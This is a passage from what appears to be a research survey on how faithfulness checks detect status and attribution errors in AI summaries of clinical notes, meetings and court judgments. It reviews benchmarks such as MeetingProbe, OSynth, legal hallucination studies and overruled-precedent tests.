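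Of the 3,943 links to clinical facts, 618 (15.7%) had a label other than "present". Most of these were absent (442), followed by possible (94) and historical (71). Counting every mention in the notes, the share was lower, at 11.5%. Stinard derives a ceiling from the first figure for any system that ignores status:

highest possible accuracy = 1 − share not present = 1 − 0.157 = 84.3%

The formula assumes that the system has to give all mentions of a condition the same status, and that "present" is the best choice. "Absent" is sometimes better: if seven of a record's ten mentions of pneumonia are denials, calling every mention "absent" gives 70% accuracy and calling every mention "present" gives 30%. The 84.3% figure also assumes that the program's own labels are correct, and it applies only to systems that discard the surrounding words, such as a database that stores "pneumonia" without "no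 evidence of". A language model that reads the original note has access to the denial, so 84.3% is not a limit on AI summaries in general.

The next table shows how Claude Opus 4.6 did with different material, according to an automatic keyword scorer.

| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The question only | 21.8% |
| Passages from a standard meaning-based search | 50.8% |
| Passages and graph, no labels | 50.0% |
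| Passages and graph, with labels | 46.2% |
| The same, with facts selected to suit the question | 60.2% |
| All the patient's notes | 59.2% |

Adding labels alone lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, which was not statistically significant. Accuracy rose from 66.4% to 89.1% on questions about negation but fell from 42% to 12% on questions about past conditions. In one typical mistake, the model treated "history of depression" as meaning that the depression was over. Results improved when the system also used the type of question to choose facts, for example by retrieving only current conditions for a question about current conditions. This version scored 8.84 points higher than the standard search on the 362 questions left after excluding faulty ones.

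That gain is modest, and the scorer that measured it is unreliable. For questions about current conditions, it checks for words such as "current", so it would accept "not found in current records" when the right answer is "currently active". Giving the model all the notes worked almost as well.

Two outside physicians rated answers to 50 of the questions, and the share that both judged correct rose from 24% to 46%. This 22-point gain is the paper's main result, but it mostly shows the value of having the records, because the comparison model had seen none. One physician's ratings alone showed a difference of only 2 points. Stinard designed both the system and the test, and founded a company that is exploring commercial use of the technology.

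On 189 mentions, the program agreed with a physician (Stinard) 89.4% of the time. It caught every "possible" finding, but half of its "possible" labels were wrong. In "edema, likely due to noncompliance", for instance, only the cause of the swelling is in doubt. The program also treated "history of heart failure" as a resolved condition, although clinicians usually mean a chronic one. Such mistakes got into the benchmark's answer key, which began as automatic output. In an audit, Stinard judged 56% of the reference answers to be less than fully correct, and in eight questions the key attributed a relative's disease to the patient.

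### From labels to a summary check

These methods label findings in notes, and the same labels can be used to check a summary. A checker would extract the findings from the note and the summary, label each one, match those that refer to the same condition and compare the labels. Here is a constructed example.

> Note: Denies chest pain. Possible pneumonia on X-ray. Asthma as a child, none since. Mother has diabetes. Return if a rash develops.
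>
> Summary: The patient has pneumonia, asthma and diabetes but no chest pain.

| Finding | Label in the note | Label in the summary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | Absent | Absent | Agrees |
| Pneumonia | Possible | Present | Status error |
| Asthma | Past | Present | Status error |
| Diabetes | Someone else | Present | Attribution error |
| Rash | Hypothetical | Not mentioned | Left out, nothing to compare |

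Comparing labels finds all three errors and identifies the type of each. It needs a label for past conditions, though, and none of the six i2b2 labels covers those.

An error in either label can make the comparison wrong. If a labelling program is right 90% of the time and its errors in the two texts are independent, both labels will be right for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of findings. In a perfectly faithful summary with 20 findings, up to 19% of them, or about four, could be falsely flagged. At 96% accuracy, the number falls to between one and two.

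In practice the errors won't be independent, because the same program labels both texts. Sometimes this helps, since a phrase copied into the summary will probably get the same wrong label in both places and won't be flagged as a mismatch. But it can also hide a real error. If the program labels "history of heart failure" as resolved, and the summary wrongly states that the heart failure has resolved, the labels match and the error is missed.

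### When a record changes its mind

Matching is harder when a condition's status changes during a hospital stay. Suppose Monday's note has "possible pneumonia" and Thursday's has "CT scan confirms pneumonia". A summary written on Friday should report pneumonia as confirmed, but the checker would wrongly reject it if it used Monday's mention instead of Thursday's.

| Mention used for comparison | "The patient has pneumonia" (correct) | "The patient may have pneumonia" (out of date) |
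|---|---|---|
| The first | False alarm | Passes |
| Any that agrees | Passes | Passes |
| The latest | Passes | Flagged |

Using the latest mention works best here, but it can still give wrong results. If Friday's note contains a paragraph copied from Monday, the latest mention is again "possible". The checker would also flag a summary that correctly states "doctors suspected pneumonia on Monday", because its label differs from Thursday's. A more careful checker would compare labels for the same date. It would need both the date a condition held and the date someone recorded it, which Stinard's graph stores separately.

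Matching can also fail because the note and the summary use different words. A medical dictionary can easily pair "CHF" with "heart failure", but a summary might replace "pneumonia" with the broader term "chest infection". Guellil and colleagues found that notes sometimes only imply a condition, for example by describing someone's mobility, or spread the evidence for it over separate words. If the checker can't find the matching passage, it may report a status error as an invented finding.

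Labels are also coarse. "Probably pneumonia" and "pneumonia cannot be excluded" are both labelled "possible", so a summary could swap one for the other without changing the label. The check would miss many of the smaller shifts in certainty that Belem and colleagues measured in X-ray reports. It also cannot correct errors in the source. If an ambient scribe's transcript already attributes a wife's words to the patient, the labels will match even though they identify the wrong person.

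### What clinical evaluations report

Studies of extraction usually give results for each label, but evaluations of clinical summaries often count all unfaithful content as "hallucination". *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina et al., 2026) cites a review of 30 studies of medical summaries in which hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%, depending on the task and how the researchers measured them. According to that review, 44% of hallucinations could affect diagnosis or treatment. Neither figure separates a disease the model invented from one that a doctor only suspected.

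Khoruzhaya and colleagues developed a 24-item checklist of what such studies should report. Its items include hallucination detection, and its suggested clinical measures include whether the summary puts events in the right order. But no item specifically covers whether a finding is current, suspected or about a relative. A study could follow the whole checklist without showing how often summaries presented suspected conditions as diagnoses. The checklist is only a reporting standard, though, and some studies may well count these errors separately.

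The type of error matters because the consequences differ. Stinard's safety score gives double weight to errors that report an absent condition as present, on the grounds that treating a disease the patient doesn't have is usually more dangerous than missing one. Stinard did not test this default weight, and missing a cancer could easily be worse than wrongly reporting asthma. If a study publishes only a total, nobody can apply a weighting or argue about the right one. A count for each change of label, such as "possible" to "present" or "someone else" to "patient", would be enough.

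## Meeting methods that test decisions and speakers

A decision in a meeting usually takes several turns and more than one speaker, whereas a medical note often gives a finding and its status in the same sentence. The survey *Abstractive Meeting Summarization* (2022) illustrates this with an invented conversation. A project manager asks what colour a product's cover should be, a designer suggests a few fruit colours plus black, two colleagues like the idea, and the manager closes with "OK. Let's go with that." The manager's last line shows that the group made a decision but doesn't name the colours. The designer's line names them but doesn't show that anyone accepted them.

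### Issue, proposal and agreement

In *Modelling and Detecting Decisions in Multi-party Dialogue* (2008), Fernández, Frampton and colleagues had already labelled the parts of such exchanges in 17 recordings from the AMI corpus, in which four people play a company's design team.

| Label | What it marks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | The topic that needs a decision | "Are we going to have a backup?" |
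| Proposal | The first statement of what the group goes on to adopt | "I think maybe we could just go for the kinetic energy" |
| Restatement | A later line that confirms or sums it up | "Okay, fully kinetic energy" |
| Agreement | A sign that someone accepts it | "Yeah" |

A line can have two labels, and "Okay, fully kinetic energy" also counts as agreement.

The kinetic energy proposal is even more tentative than Lena's "We could move the night shift to Leeds", but it became a decision because the others accepted it. The help desk conversation ends without such acceptance. A checker therefore can't separate suggestions from decisions from the hedges in a proposal alone.

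| Speaker | Words | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Lena | We could move the night shift to Leeds. | A possible proposal |
| Tom | Lena's suggestion would probably save money, but I haven't seen the costs. | A comment with a reservation |
| Priya | Then the team can decide in March. | A postponement |

Strictly, Lena's line gets no label, because the scheme keeps "proposal" for ideas that the group adopts. The scheme also has no label for disagreement, though Fernández and colleagues mention one as a possible addition. The case would be harder if Priya had said "Okay, the team can decide in March". She would have been agreeing to wait, but a program that treated every "okay" as agreement to the latest idea would record a decision about Leeds.

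People find these labels difficult too. Two of the paper's authors did the labelling, and on the two meetings they both covered, kappa ranged from 0.63 to 0.73 and was lowest for the agreement label. Other researchers had already marked decision-related lines in the same meetings, starting from written summaries of each meeting's decisions. Only 12% of the lines that Fernández and colleagues labelled were also in that earlier set. The two teams used different definitions, and the earlier method left out almost every "yeah". But they also sometimes disagreed about where a decision had taken place, so even an expert's list of decisions is partly judgement.

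In 2008, Fernández and colleagues also trained a program to find stretches of talk that contain a decision. It first guessed the label of each line, then looked for typical patterns among nearby labels. Its F1 score was 58%, compared with 52% when it ignored agreement. So words such as "yeah", which a summary would normally drop, help show that a decision was made. Current models are far more capable, but they need the same evidence to identify decisions.

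All the decisions in this collection included an issue, a proposal and some agreement. That pattern may fit a design team that talks everything through, but a manager can decide alone, and people can agree by nodding. A checker that required spoken agreement would reject some real decisions.

### Searching for questions that assistants get wrong

Newer tests give a language model the whole transcript. Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-as-Search*, built MeetingProbe, a collection of 3,009 questions and answers about 20 meetings. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, wanted to find out where meeting assistants fail. Instead of writing a fixed list of questions, they had several GPT-5.2 agents search for questions that an assistant would answer badly. Each round has five steps:

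1. A planner chooses ten kinds of question to try, such as who said something or which event came first. It sees earlier questions and their scores, but never the transcript.
2. A generator reads the transcript and writes a natural question of each kind.
3. A filter rejects questions that the transcript can't answer, that ask for an opinion or that sound like an exam.
4. The assistant answers the remaining questions.
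5. A judge, MARC (Meeting Answer Rating & Calibration), scores the answers, and the planner uses the scores in the next round.

The search runs for 20 rounds, so each assistant faces up to 200 questions per meeting. The planner can explore a new kind of question, try a productive kind on another part of the transcript, or move away from one that finds nothing. To help it choose, the system gives each kind of question a priority:

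priority = failure rate + √(ln *N* / *k*)

*N* is the number of questions so far, and *k* is the number of that kind. A near-miss counts as half a failure. After 100 questions, a kind that the system has tried 20 times with a failure rate of 15% has a priority of 0.15 + 0.48 = 0.63. A kind that it has tried only three times, without any failures, has a priority of 1.24. This keeps the search from settling too early on the first weakness it finds.

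An answer fails if MARC gives it 3 or less out of 5 for either faithfulness or completeness. The table shows the average failure rates for the three assistants.

| Meetings | GPT-5.2-chat | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product design (6) | 7.0% | 14.5% | 20.2% |
| Academic research (6) | 5.8% | 12.1% | 18.3% |
| Parliamentary (8) | 3.4% | 5.4% | 9.5% |
| All 20 | 5.2% | 10.1% | 15.3% |

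Parliamentary sessions, with their formal turns, caused the fewest failures. Informal talk that jumps between topics caused more.

These are not everyday failure rates, because the search is designed to find hard questions and generates more of them once it finds a weakness. In an experiment on five of the transcripts, 7.1% of answers failed with the full search, compared with 2.9% when the system chose kinds of question at random. Removing the priority formula lowered the rate to 6.2%, which was not a statistically significant drop, so most of the effect came from the planner's use of earlier results. Even 2.9% is not an everyday rate, because the questions were not drawn from those real users ask.

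The rates also don't carry over to summaries. If a user asks who first raised an objection, the assistant has to name someone or admit that it doesn't know, but in a summary it can leave the point out. But a summary also makes many claims, each of which can be wrong. MeetingProbe is better evidence of which mistakes assistants make than of how many mistakes typical minutes contain.

### Eight kinds of failure

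A language model grouped the 1,049 failures into eight categories. The table gives each category's share of all failures and of each assistant's failures.

| Category | What the assistant did | All | GPT-5.2-chat | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident paraphrase | Turned a vague remark into a definite claim | 27.3% | 29.4% | 24.6% | 28.3% |
| Unjustified quantification | Gave an exact count or a "complete" list without support | 16.9% | 20.3% | 21.5% | 12.6% |
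| Speaker misattribution | Credited a statement to the wrong person | 16.0% | 10.7% | 13.5% | 19.5% |
| Overstated decision finality | Presented tentative talk as settled | 13.4% | 8.5% | 17.5% | 12.4% |
| Fabricated action items | Turned general discussion into tasks with owners or deadlines | 10.4% | 15.8% | 8.3% | 9.9% |
| False temporal precedence | Got the order of events wrong | 8.6% | 8.5% | 8.3% | 8.8% |
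| Mischaracterized intent | Gave someone the wrong reason for a view | 4.0% | 2.3% | 4.0% | 4.6% |
| Unsupported participant list | Named a set of people without support | 3.3% | 4.0% | 2.3% | 3.8% |

Misattribution and overstated finality, which together make up 29% of the failures, are clear attribution and status errors. Some fabricated action items are too, because they turn an idea that someone merely mentioned into a commitment, but others are inventions. Overconfident paraphrase includes cases where the summary dropped a speaker's doubt, but also wrong guesses about what a speaker meant by "this". One failure fitted no category, and a different model might have sorted the failures differently.

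Khairy and colleagues call fabricated action items the distinctive failure of GPT-5.2-chat, the strongest of the three assistants. Fabricated action items were a larger share of failures for GPT-5.2-chat than for GPT-4.1-mini, but GPT-5.2-chat produced fewer of them. The percentages work out to about 28 of its 177 failures, compared with about 52 of 523 for GPT-4.1-mini.

Khairy and colleagues gave each question that an assistant failed to the other assistants and to two models from other companies, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B. All five models failed 124 of the 1,047 questions left after duplicates were removed. These 124 may be useful for testing newer models, although a question can also be among them because the judge makes the same mistake each time.

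### How good the judge is

All these results depend on MARC, which is GPT-5.2 with detailed scoring instructions. It receives only the transcript, the question and the answer, not the weakness the planner was testing for. It scores each answer from 1 to 5 on faithfulness, which covers invention, distortion and misattribution, and on completeness, which covers missing information.

Khairy and colleagues used answers about six meetings to refine the instructions, then tested MARC on 90 answers about six other meetings. The test set included good, thin and deliberately damaged answers. MARC identified failures with 85% precision and 81% recall (it missed about one failure in five), for an F1 of 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.90).

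The expected ratings for this test came from three runs of another model, Claude Sonnet 4, and the researchers then audited them against the transcripts. Using a model from a different company reduces the risk that the results merely reflect preferences common to GPT judges and GPT assistants. Even so, the F1 score mainly measures how well MARC's ratings agree with those of other models. Some of the damaged answers were cut short or falsely claimed that the meeting had not covered the topic, and a judge can detect those without checking who said what.

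In a second test, GPT-5.2 inserted one error into each of 239 answers that MARC had scored well, and quoted a transcript passage that contradicted the error. A program confirmed that each passage appeared in the transcript. MARC then scored 219 of the 239 altered answers (91.6%) low enough to fail.

| Planted error | Found |
|---|---|
| Wrong time or order | 12 of 12 |
| Wrong speaker | 93 of 95 |
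| Reversed claim | 55 of 58 |
| Invented detail | 15 of 18 |
| Changed number | 44 of 56 |

The result for wrong speakers is encouraging, though planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. None of the five types of planted error turns a suggestion into a decision or removes a "probably", so the test doesn't show how many of these cases MARC misses. MARC does catch at least some, since overstated finality made up 13.4% of the failures it flagged. The test also doesn't measure false alarms, because every answer in it contained an error.

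### Rebuilding what each speaker said

MARC evaluates an answer as a whole. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) instead tests, for each speaker in a debate, whether a reader of the summary could work out what that person said. The paper first uses a toy debate to show why ordinary similarity scores don't measure this. John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul thinks that would waste money, and Ringo would prefer pastries. The first two columns of scores compare the whole summary with the debate, and the last comes from the paper's own method.

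| Summary | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore | BERTScore by speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's views swapped | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Correct paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Both ordinary scores rate the correct paraphrase below the summary that swaps John's and Paul's views. ROUGE-2 gives it almost nothing.

In their method, a second language model reads only the summary and writes down what it attributes to each speaker. A program compares each reconstruction with the person's original speech and averages the results:

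speaker fidelity = (1/*n*) × sum of BERTScore(original speech, reconstruction)

where *n* is the number of speeches. If the summary has swapped two speakers, both reconstructions will match the wrong speech. If it has left someone out, there is nothing to reconstruct. BERTScore also has separate precision and recall values, which help to tell these cases apart. Low recall means that much of a speech is missing from the summary, while low precision means that the summary credits the speaker with things they didn't say.

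The method scores the paraphrase above both faulty summaries, but the paraphrase's 0.56 is much closer to the 0.50 for swapped views than to the 0.77 for the faithful summary. With these scores, no pass mark could reliably separate harmless rewording from misattribution, so the method is better suited to comparing groups of speakers than to approving a single summary.

The reconstruction step itself seems reliable. Three people checked what the model Qwen3 had extracted for 30 speakers and judged 96% of the extractions accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues repeated the step with other models on 147 speeches, the scores from any two models correlated at 0.74 or higher.

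They applied the method to 2,000 summaries, written by five models, of 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006. Speakers in the middle of a debate fared worst in most models, and the small models Phi-4 and Gemma 3 left many of them out altogether. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on this. It helped to summarize each speech separately, combine the results by theme (positions, issues, arguments and proposals), and only then write the final summary. Speakers of languages with less training data also fared worse, even when the models worked from the official English translation. The Claude models covered left-of-centre speakers more fully than others, mainly by leaving out less of what they said.

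Most of these findings therefore concern omission. The study doesn't report how often a summary credited a view to the wrong politician, although its method could help find such cases.

The method is also weak at detecting status errors. Given the summary "On Tom's suggestion, the team decided to move the night shift to Leeds", the second model would reconstruct nothing for Lena and a proposal that Tom never made, so both speakers' scores should fall. If the summary credited Lena instead, her reconstruction would match what she said, even though the team had decided nothing. Scoring each speaker can easily miss a false decision because a decision by "the team" isn't any one person's contribution.

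### Errors between turns and within them

Ramnath and colleagues had people label errors in 192 summaries of conversations with an AI assistant. They separated errors about the structure of a dialogue from errors about what someone said within a turn. Two annotators checked each summary for each type of error, marked the sentences where it occurred and explained why. The researchers then settled any disagreements and tested whether language models could find the same errors. The table gives the models' balanced accuracy for whole summaries, where guessing would score 50%.

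| Level | Error | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Turns in the wrong order | 78% | 73% |
| Dialogue | Missed turn | 83% | 60% |
| Dialogue | Wrong speaker | 71% | 73% |
| Dialogue | Assumption about a speaker's identity, such as gender | – | – |
| Dialogue | Something a speaker said presented as fact | 78% | 57% |
| Within a turn | Details linked to the wrong items | 69% | 54% |
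| Within a turn | Changed meaning | 55% | 52% |
| Within a turn | Invented statement by a speaker | 63% | 65% |
| Within a turn | Added explanation from outside the conversation | 73% | 73% |
| Within a turn | Any missing detail | – | – |

The dashes mark an error that never occurred in these summaries and one that the researchers considered too strict to test.

The two levels help show where a summary went wrong. In their data, statements presented as fact tended to come at the start of a summary. Users often opened by explaining why they needed help, and the summary repeated this as if it were established. Invented statements and added explanations mostly came at the end, where the summarizer often added a closing comment.

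The "changed meaning" row matters most for status errors because it covers exaggeration and questions rewritten as statements. A suggestion reported as a decision would probably go there too. Both models did little better than guessing on this category, and two smaller models did no better. Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the models tolerate changes of meaning that their annotators did not. But the category also includes plain substitutions, such as "tofu" for "mushroom", so the result doesn't show how well the models detect status errors in particular. A separate label for changed status would help to measure that.

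Describing the error types to the judges helped only modestly. When asked whether a summary contained any hallucination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 65.4% with a basic definition to 68.4% with the detailed list. GPT-5 gained one point, and Llama 3.1 70B got worse.

Speakers are also easier to track in these conversations than in a meeting. Each conversation has two speakers, "Human" and "Assistant", who take turns. In a meeting where five colleagues interrupt one another, there are more ways for a summary to name the wrong person, and a judge has more to check.

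### Meetings with a known outcome

With a real meeting, someone has to work out from the transcript who agreed to do what. *OSynth* (Porada, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this problem by using invented meetings. The researchers, who work at Otter.ai, which makes a meeting notetaker, had a language model create 160 organizations, each with staff, projects, decisions and unfinished tasks. The model then used this hidden record, or "latent state", to generate 2,126 meetings along with emails, slides and documents. Synthetic voices turned the transcripts into 570 hours of audio.

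The test compares a system's notes with the record. For example, if the record shows that a task was assigned to Devon Ashby, the notes should too. Porada and colleagues tested two sets of models on 238 meetings, with three amounts of information.

| What the system received | OpenAI: correct owner of a task | Gemini: correct owner of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Audio only | 48.5% | 6.9% |
| Audio and its own notes from earlier meetings | 50.4% | 7.1% |
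| All that plus staff names, voice samples, emails and slides | 69.0% | 63.0% |

The gain is clear within each column, but the columns cannot be compared with each other because the OpenAI system got credit for partly correct names while the Gemini system needed an exact match. In one meeting, the OpenAI system assigned Devon's task to "Bevan" when it had only the audio, to "Devin" when it also had its earlier notes, and to "Devon" only when it had the full set of information. In a smaller test with 50 meetings, adding only the written material raised the OpenAI system's accuracy from 52.4% to 75.2%, and adding only the voice samples raised it to 69.8%.

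Many of these errors therefore arise before summarization, when the software identifies speakers and spells their names. An attribution error in the stricter sense would give Devon's task to a real colleague, whereas "Bevan" is an invented person. The owner score counts both as wrong.

Porada and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score each summary's faithfulness from 1 to 5. They told it to ignore speaker attribution and treat names only as tags, because other measures cover them. A summary could therefore score 5 even if it credited every statement to the wrong person. The other measures catch only some of these errors. One checks the owners of tasks, and another checks whether the system gives a person the same name from one meeting to the next. Neither would detect that a summary had credited Lena's suggestion to Tom, unless the suggestion had also become a task.

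The record of each meeting's decisions and tasks is not fully independent of the transcript. Other models rewrote the drafts to make the meetings more realistic, adding interruptions and loose ends, and a language model then extracted the decisions and tasks from the rewritten versions. If it mistook a loose end for a commitment, the mistake would become part of the answer key. The rewritten meetings were realistic enough that people shown a real excerpt next to a synthetic one identified the synthetic one only 56.3% of the time. Still, Porada and colleagues do not claim that their figures apply to real recordings.

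### The same two errors under each method

The second sentence of the help desk summary credits Lena's suggestion to Tom and reports a postponed decision as made. The table compares how well each method could detect these two errors if it were adapted, where necessary, to check summaries.

| Method | Lena's suggestion credited to Tom | Postponed decision reported as made |
|---|---|---|
| Issue, proposal and agreement labels | Not by themselves, since they mark what a line does and not who said it | Yes, if the labels are right, because nobody agrees to the move |
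| MARC | Probably, since it found 93 of 95 planted speaker errors | Sometimes, but its success rate is unknown |
| Reconstruction by speaker | Yes, as lower scores for both people | Probably not |
| The ten error types, with a model as judge | Often, with a balanced accuracy of 71% to 73% | Unreliably, as part of "changed meaning" |
| OSynth's scores | Only if the suggestion became a task | Perhaps, through the faithfulness score |

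Every method except the first either is better suited to finding speaker errors than status errors or has clearer evidence for finding speaker errors. A checker can look up a name in the transcript, but it has to follow several turns to establish whether a group decided something. A status check could use the old decision labels. For every "decided" or "agreed" in a summary, a checker could ask a model to quote the line with the proposal and the line where someone accepted it. If the model found no acceptance, a person could check whether the group had decided in some other way. None of these studies tests such a check on summaries.

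All the methods except OSynth also start from a transcript, so wrong speaker names in it can distort their results too.

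## Legal methods that test who said it and whether it still holds

A meeting transcript normally names the speaker of each line. A court judgment has one author or a few, but much of its text reports what other people said, including the parties' arguments, the witnesses' evidence and the rulings of lower courts. Judges often explain a losing argument at length before they reject it. A judgment can also lose its force years later if another court overrules it. A legal summary therefore has to show correctly whose statement it repeats and whether that statement is still in force.

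### An argument reported as a holding

In this constructed judgment from 2019, an appeal court decides how much notice a landlord must give before entering a flat to make repairs.

| Paragraph | Text | Whose position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tenant testified that she received no notice at all. | A witness |
| 2 | The trial judge held that the Housing Act requires 28 days' notice. | The lower court |
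| 3 | The landlord argues that seven days is enough, because repairs benefit the tenant. | A party |
| 4 | We disagree with both. The Act requires 14 days' notice. | The majority |
| 5 | Judge Moss, dissenting: I would hold that seven days is enough. | A judge who was outvoted |

A model summarizes it in one sentence:

> The court held that seven days' notice is enough, because repairs benefit the tenant.

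The court's holding (its decision on the legal question) is 14 days, given in paragraph 4. The summary takes both its number and its reason from the landlord's losing argument. The dissent makes the error harder to catch because a judge of the same court uses the word "hold" there about the same seven days. A checker that splits the summary into atomic claims could find "seven days is enough" in two paragraphs and miss that neither paragraph gives the court's decision.

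Now suppose the country's supreme court overrules this decision in 2024 and requires 21 days. "In 2019 the court held that landlords must give 14 days' notice" is still a faithful summary, but "Landlords must give 14 days' notice" is out of date. A checker given only the 2019 judgment would pass the second sentence, so it also needs the later cases to test whether a rule is in force. If the sources include both rulings, presenting the old rule as current is a status error.

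### Confusions in commercial research tools

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, documented both kinds of error in research tools sold to lawyers. They put 202 questions to LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and to two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. All three search a legal database and give the documents they find to a language model. Eighty questions were general legal research; 70 concerned particular courts, overturned cases or recent changes; 22 rested on a false premise; and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The researchers publicly registered the questions in advance, so they could not pick only those the tools had failed.

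In "Hallucination-Free? Assessing the Reliability of Leading AI Legal Research Tools", researchers read every answer themselves and counted it as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, a claim that could be true only in the sense that the links led to real documents.

By the stricter definition, Lexis+ AI hallucinated in about 17% of its answers and Westlaw's tool in 33%. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI but gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so each had more chances to include a mistake. Another labeller, without seeing the original labels, labelled 48 answers and agreed with the originals on 85.4% of them (kappa 0.77).

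The examples matter more here than the rates. The first four examples in this table come from Westlaw's tool and the last two from Lexis+ AI.

| What the tool reported | What the cited case contains |
|---|---|
| A court recognized players' intellectual property in the game *Second Life* | The court was describing what the defendant, the game's maker, had announced |
| An appeals court recognized that a federal statute was unconstitutional | A defendant argued this, and the court rejected the argument |
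| A California court found a ban on running a grocery store potentially unenforceable | The trial court found this, and the appeal court reversed it |
| The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a state programme took clients' property | A panel of its judges held this, and a larger group of judges from the same court overruled the panel |
| Police may search a car for a driver's papers, under a case called *Arturo D.* | The case cited in support had overruled *Arturo D.* |
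| A Missouri law makes unauthorized camping on state land a crime | The court struck the law down |

In the last two examples, a lawyer who clicked the link would find a real case on the right subject, but would have to read it to learn that the rule no longer applied. Westlaw's tool also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool writes its text first, then adds citations and leaves out any case that the database has flagged as bad law. If so, the filter kept the claim but removed the citation that would have warned the reader.

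Separate fields might prevent some of these confusions. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) had a language model break about 330,000 Italian tax judgments into legal questions. For each question, the model filled in the relevant facts, the legal references, the judge's reasoning and the outcome. The template has no field for the parties' arguments, so the model must leave them out or mix them into another field. A second program deletes any legal reference it cannot find in the judgment. This removes invented references but would keep a real one that only the losing side relied on.

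The 2024 hallucination rates cover false statements of every kind, so they do not measure how often the tools confused a party with a court. They also describe products from spring 2024, and LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon afterwards. Newer models are not automatically safer. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) had eight generations of ChatGPT's default model draft court documents from the same 92 prompts. About 25% of the citations in GPT-3.5's drafts were made up or had the wrong case name. The share fell to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Such errors are easier to detect than a citation to a real case that no longer holds.

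### Recognizing an overruled case

An opinion that overrules an earlier case usually names it, so a model that reads the later opinion has the information it needs. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tests whether models can use that information. In each of its 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases, a majority explicitly stated that it was overruling the earlier decision. The later opinions have a median length of 17,607 words.

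Each model received the full text of the later opinion with one of three questions:

1. Which case or cases did this opinion overrule?
2. Did this opinion overrule the earlier case? (The earlier case is named, and the answer is always "true".)
3. Did the earlier case overrule this one? (The answer is always "false", since a court cannot overrule a decision that does not exist yet.)

For the last two questions, a model could also answer "unknown".

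| Model | Names the overruled case | Confirms the overruling | Rejects the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 42.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5% | 6.4% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.1% | 1.3% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.8% | 11.9% | 91.9% |

The two best models failed differently on the second question. GPT-5 answered "false" 55 times and "unknown" three times, while Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "false" five times and "unknown" 131 times. A wrong "false" is worse than an "unknown" because it leaves an overruled case looking valid, whereas an "unknown" can be sent to a lawyer to check.

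The perfect scores on the third question are less impressive because the dates of the two cases are enough to answer it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite got most of these questions right, but when asked what a 1914 decision had overruled, it named a 1925 case that the opinion never mentions. In other answers, models named a case that the opinion only discussed, or named one overruled case when there were two. An answer counts as correct only if it names every overruled case.

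GPT-5 also did worse with older language. It named the right case in 82% of the pairs since 1954, 54% of those from 1882 to 1953, and 35% of those before 1882, though the earliest group has only 17 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results varied less, from 65% to 75%.

The weaker models scored only 1% or 2% on texts that contain the answer, which suggests that something in the set-up, as well as poor reading, held them back. All five models date from 2025, so current ones may do much better. But the test is easier than the real task in one respect, because Zhang and colleagues gave the model the overruling opinion. A tool that summarizes the earlier case has to find that opinion first.

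### How later cases treat earlier ones

Lawyers use a citator to check whether a decision still holds. This service lists later cases that cite the decision and labels how each one treats it. The best known are Shepard's, from LexisNexis, and KeyCite, from Westlaw. Overruling is the most drastic treatment. A court can also criticize an earlier decision, or "distinguish" it, which means finding that it does not apply to the new facts.

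*Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested whether language models can assign these labels. It used 239 citations that a law librarian, Paul Hellyer, had examined in a 2018 study of errors in commercial citators. Where Hellyer had accepted more than one label, any of them counted as correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on a scheme with five broad labels, at 79.1%.

| Treatment by the later court | Citations with this label | Precision | Recall |
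|---|---|---|---|
| Invalidated (for example, overruled or reversed) | 30 | 84.0% | 70.0% |
| Criticized or questioned | 49 | 79.4% | 55.1% |
| Limited or distinguished | 156 | 94.7% | 79.5% |
| Notes a conflict between courts | 16 | 35.3% | 75.0% |
| Neutral | 10 | 33.3% | 50.0% |

A program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would score 65% overall, because that label is correct for 156 of the 239 citations. The model missed nine of the 30 invalidated cases, and recall for these cases matters most for a summary. With 16 finer labels instead of the five broad ones, GPT-5-mini had the best result, at 67.7%.

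Some mistakes are much worse than others, so Demir and Canbaz also measured how far off each answer was. They ranked the labels from 1 (neutral) to 5 (invalidated) and averaged the distance between the model's label and the right one. Calling an invalidated case neutral counts as 4, while mixing up "criticized" and "limited" counts as 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.39. The measure weighs errors in both directions equally, though a lawyer would much rather check a valid case unnecessarily than rely on an overruled one.

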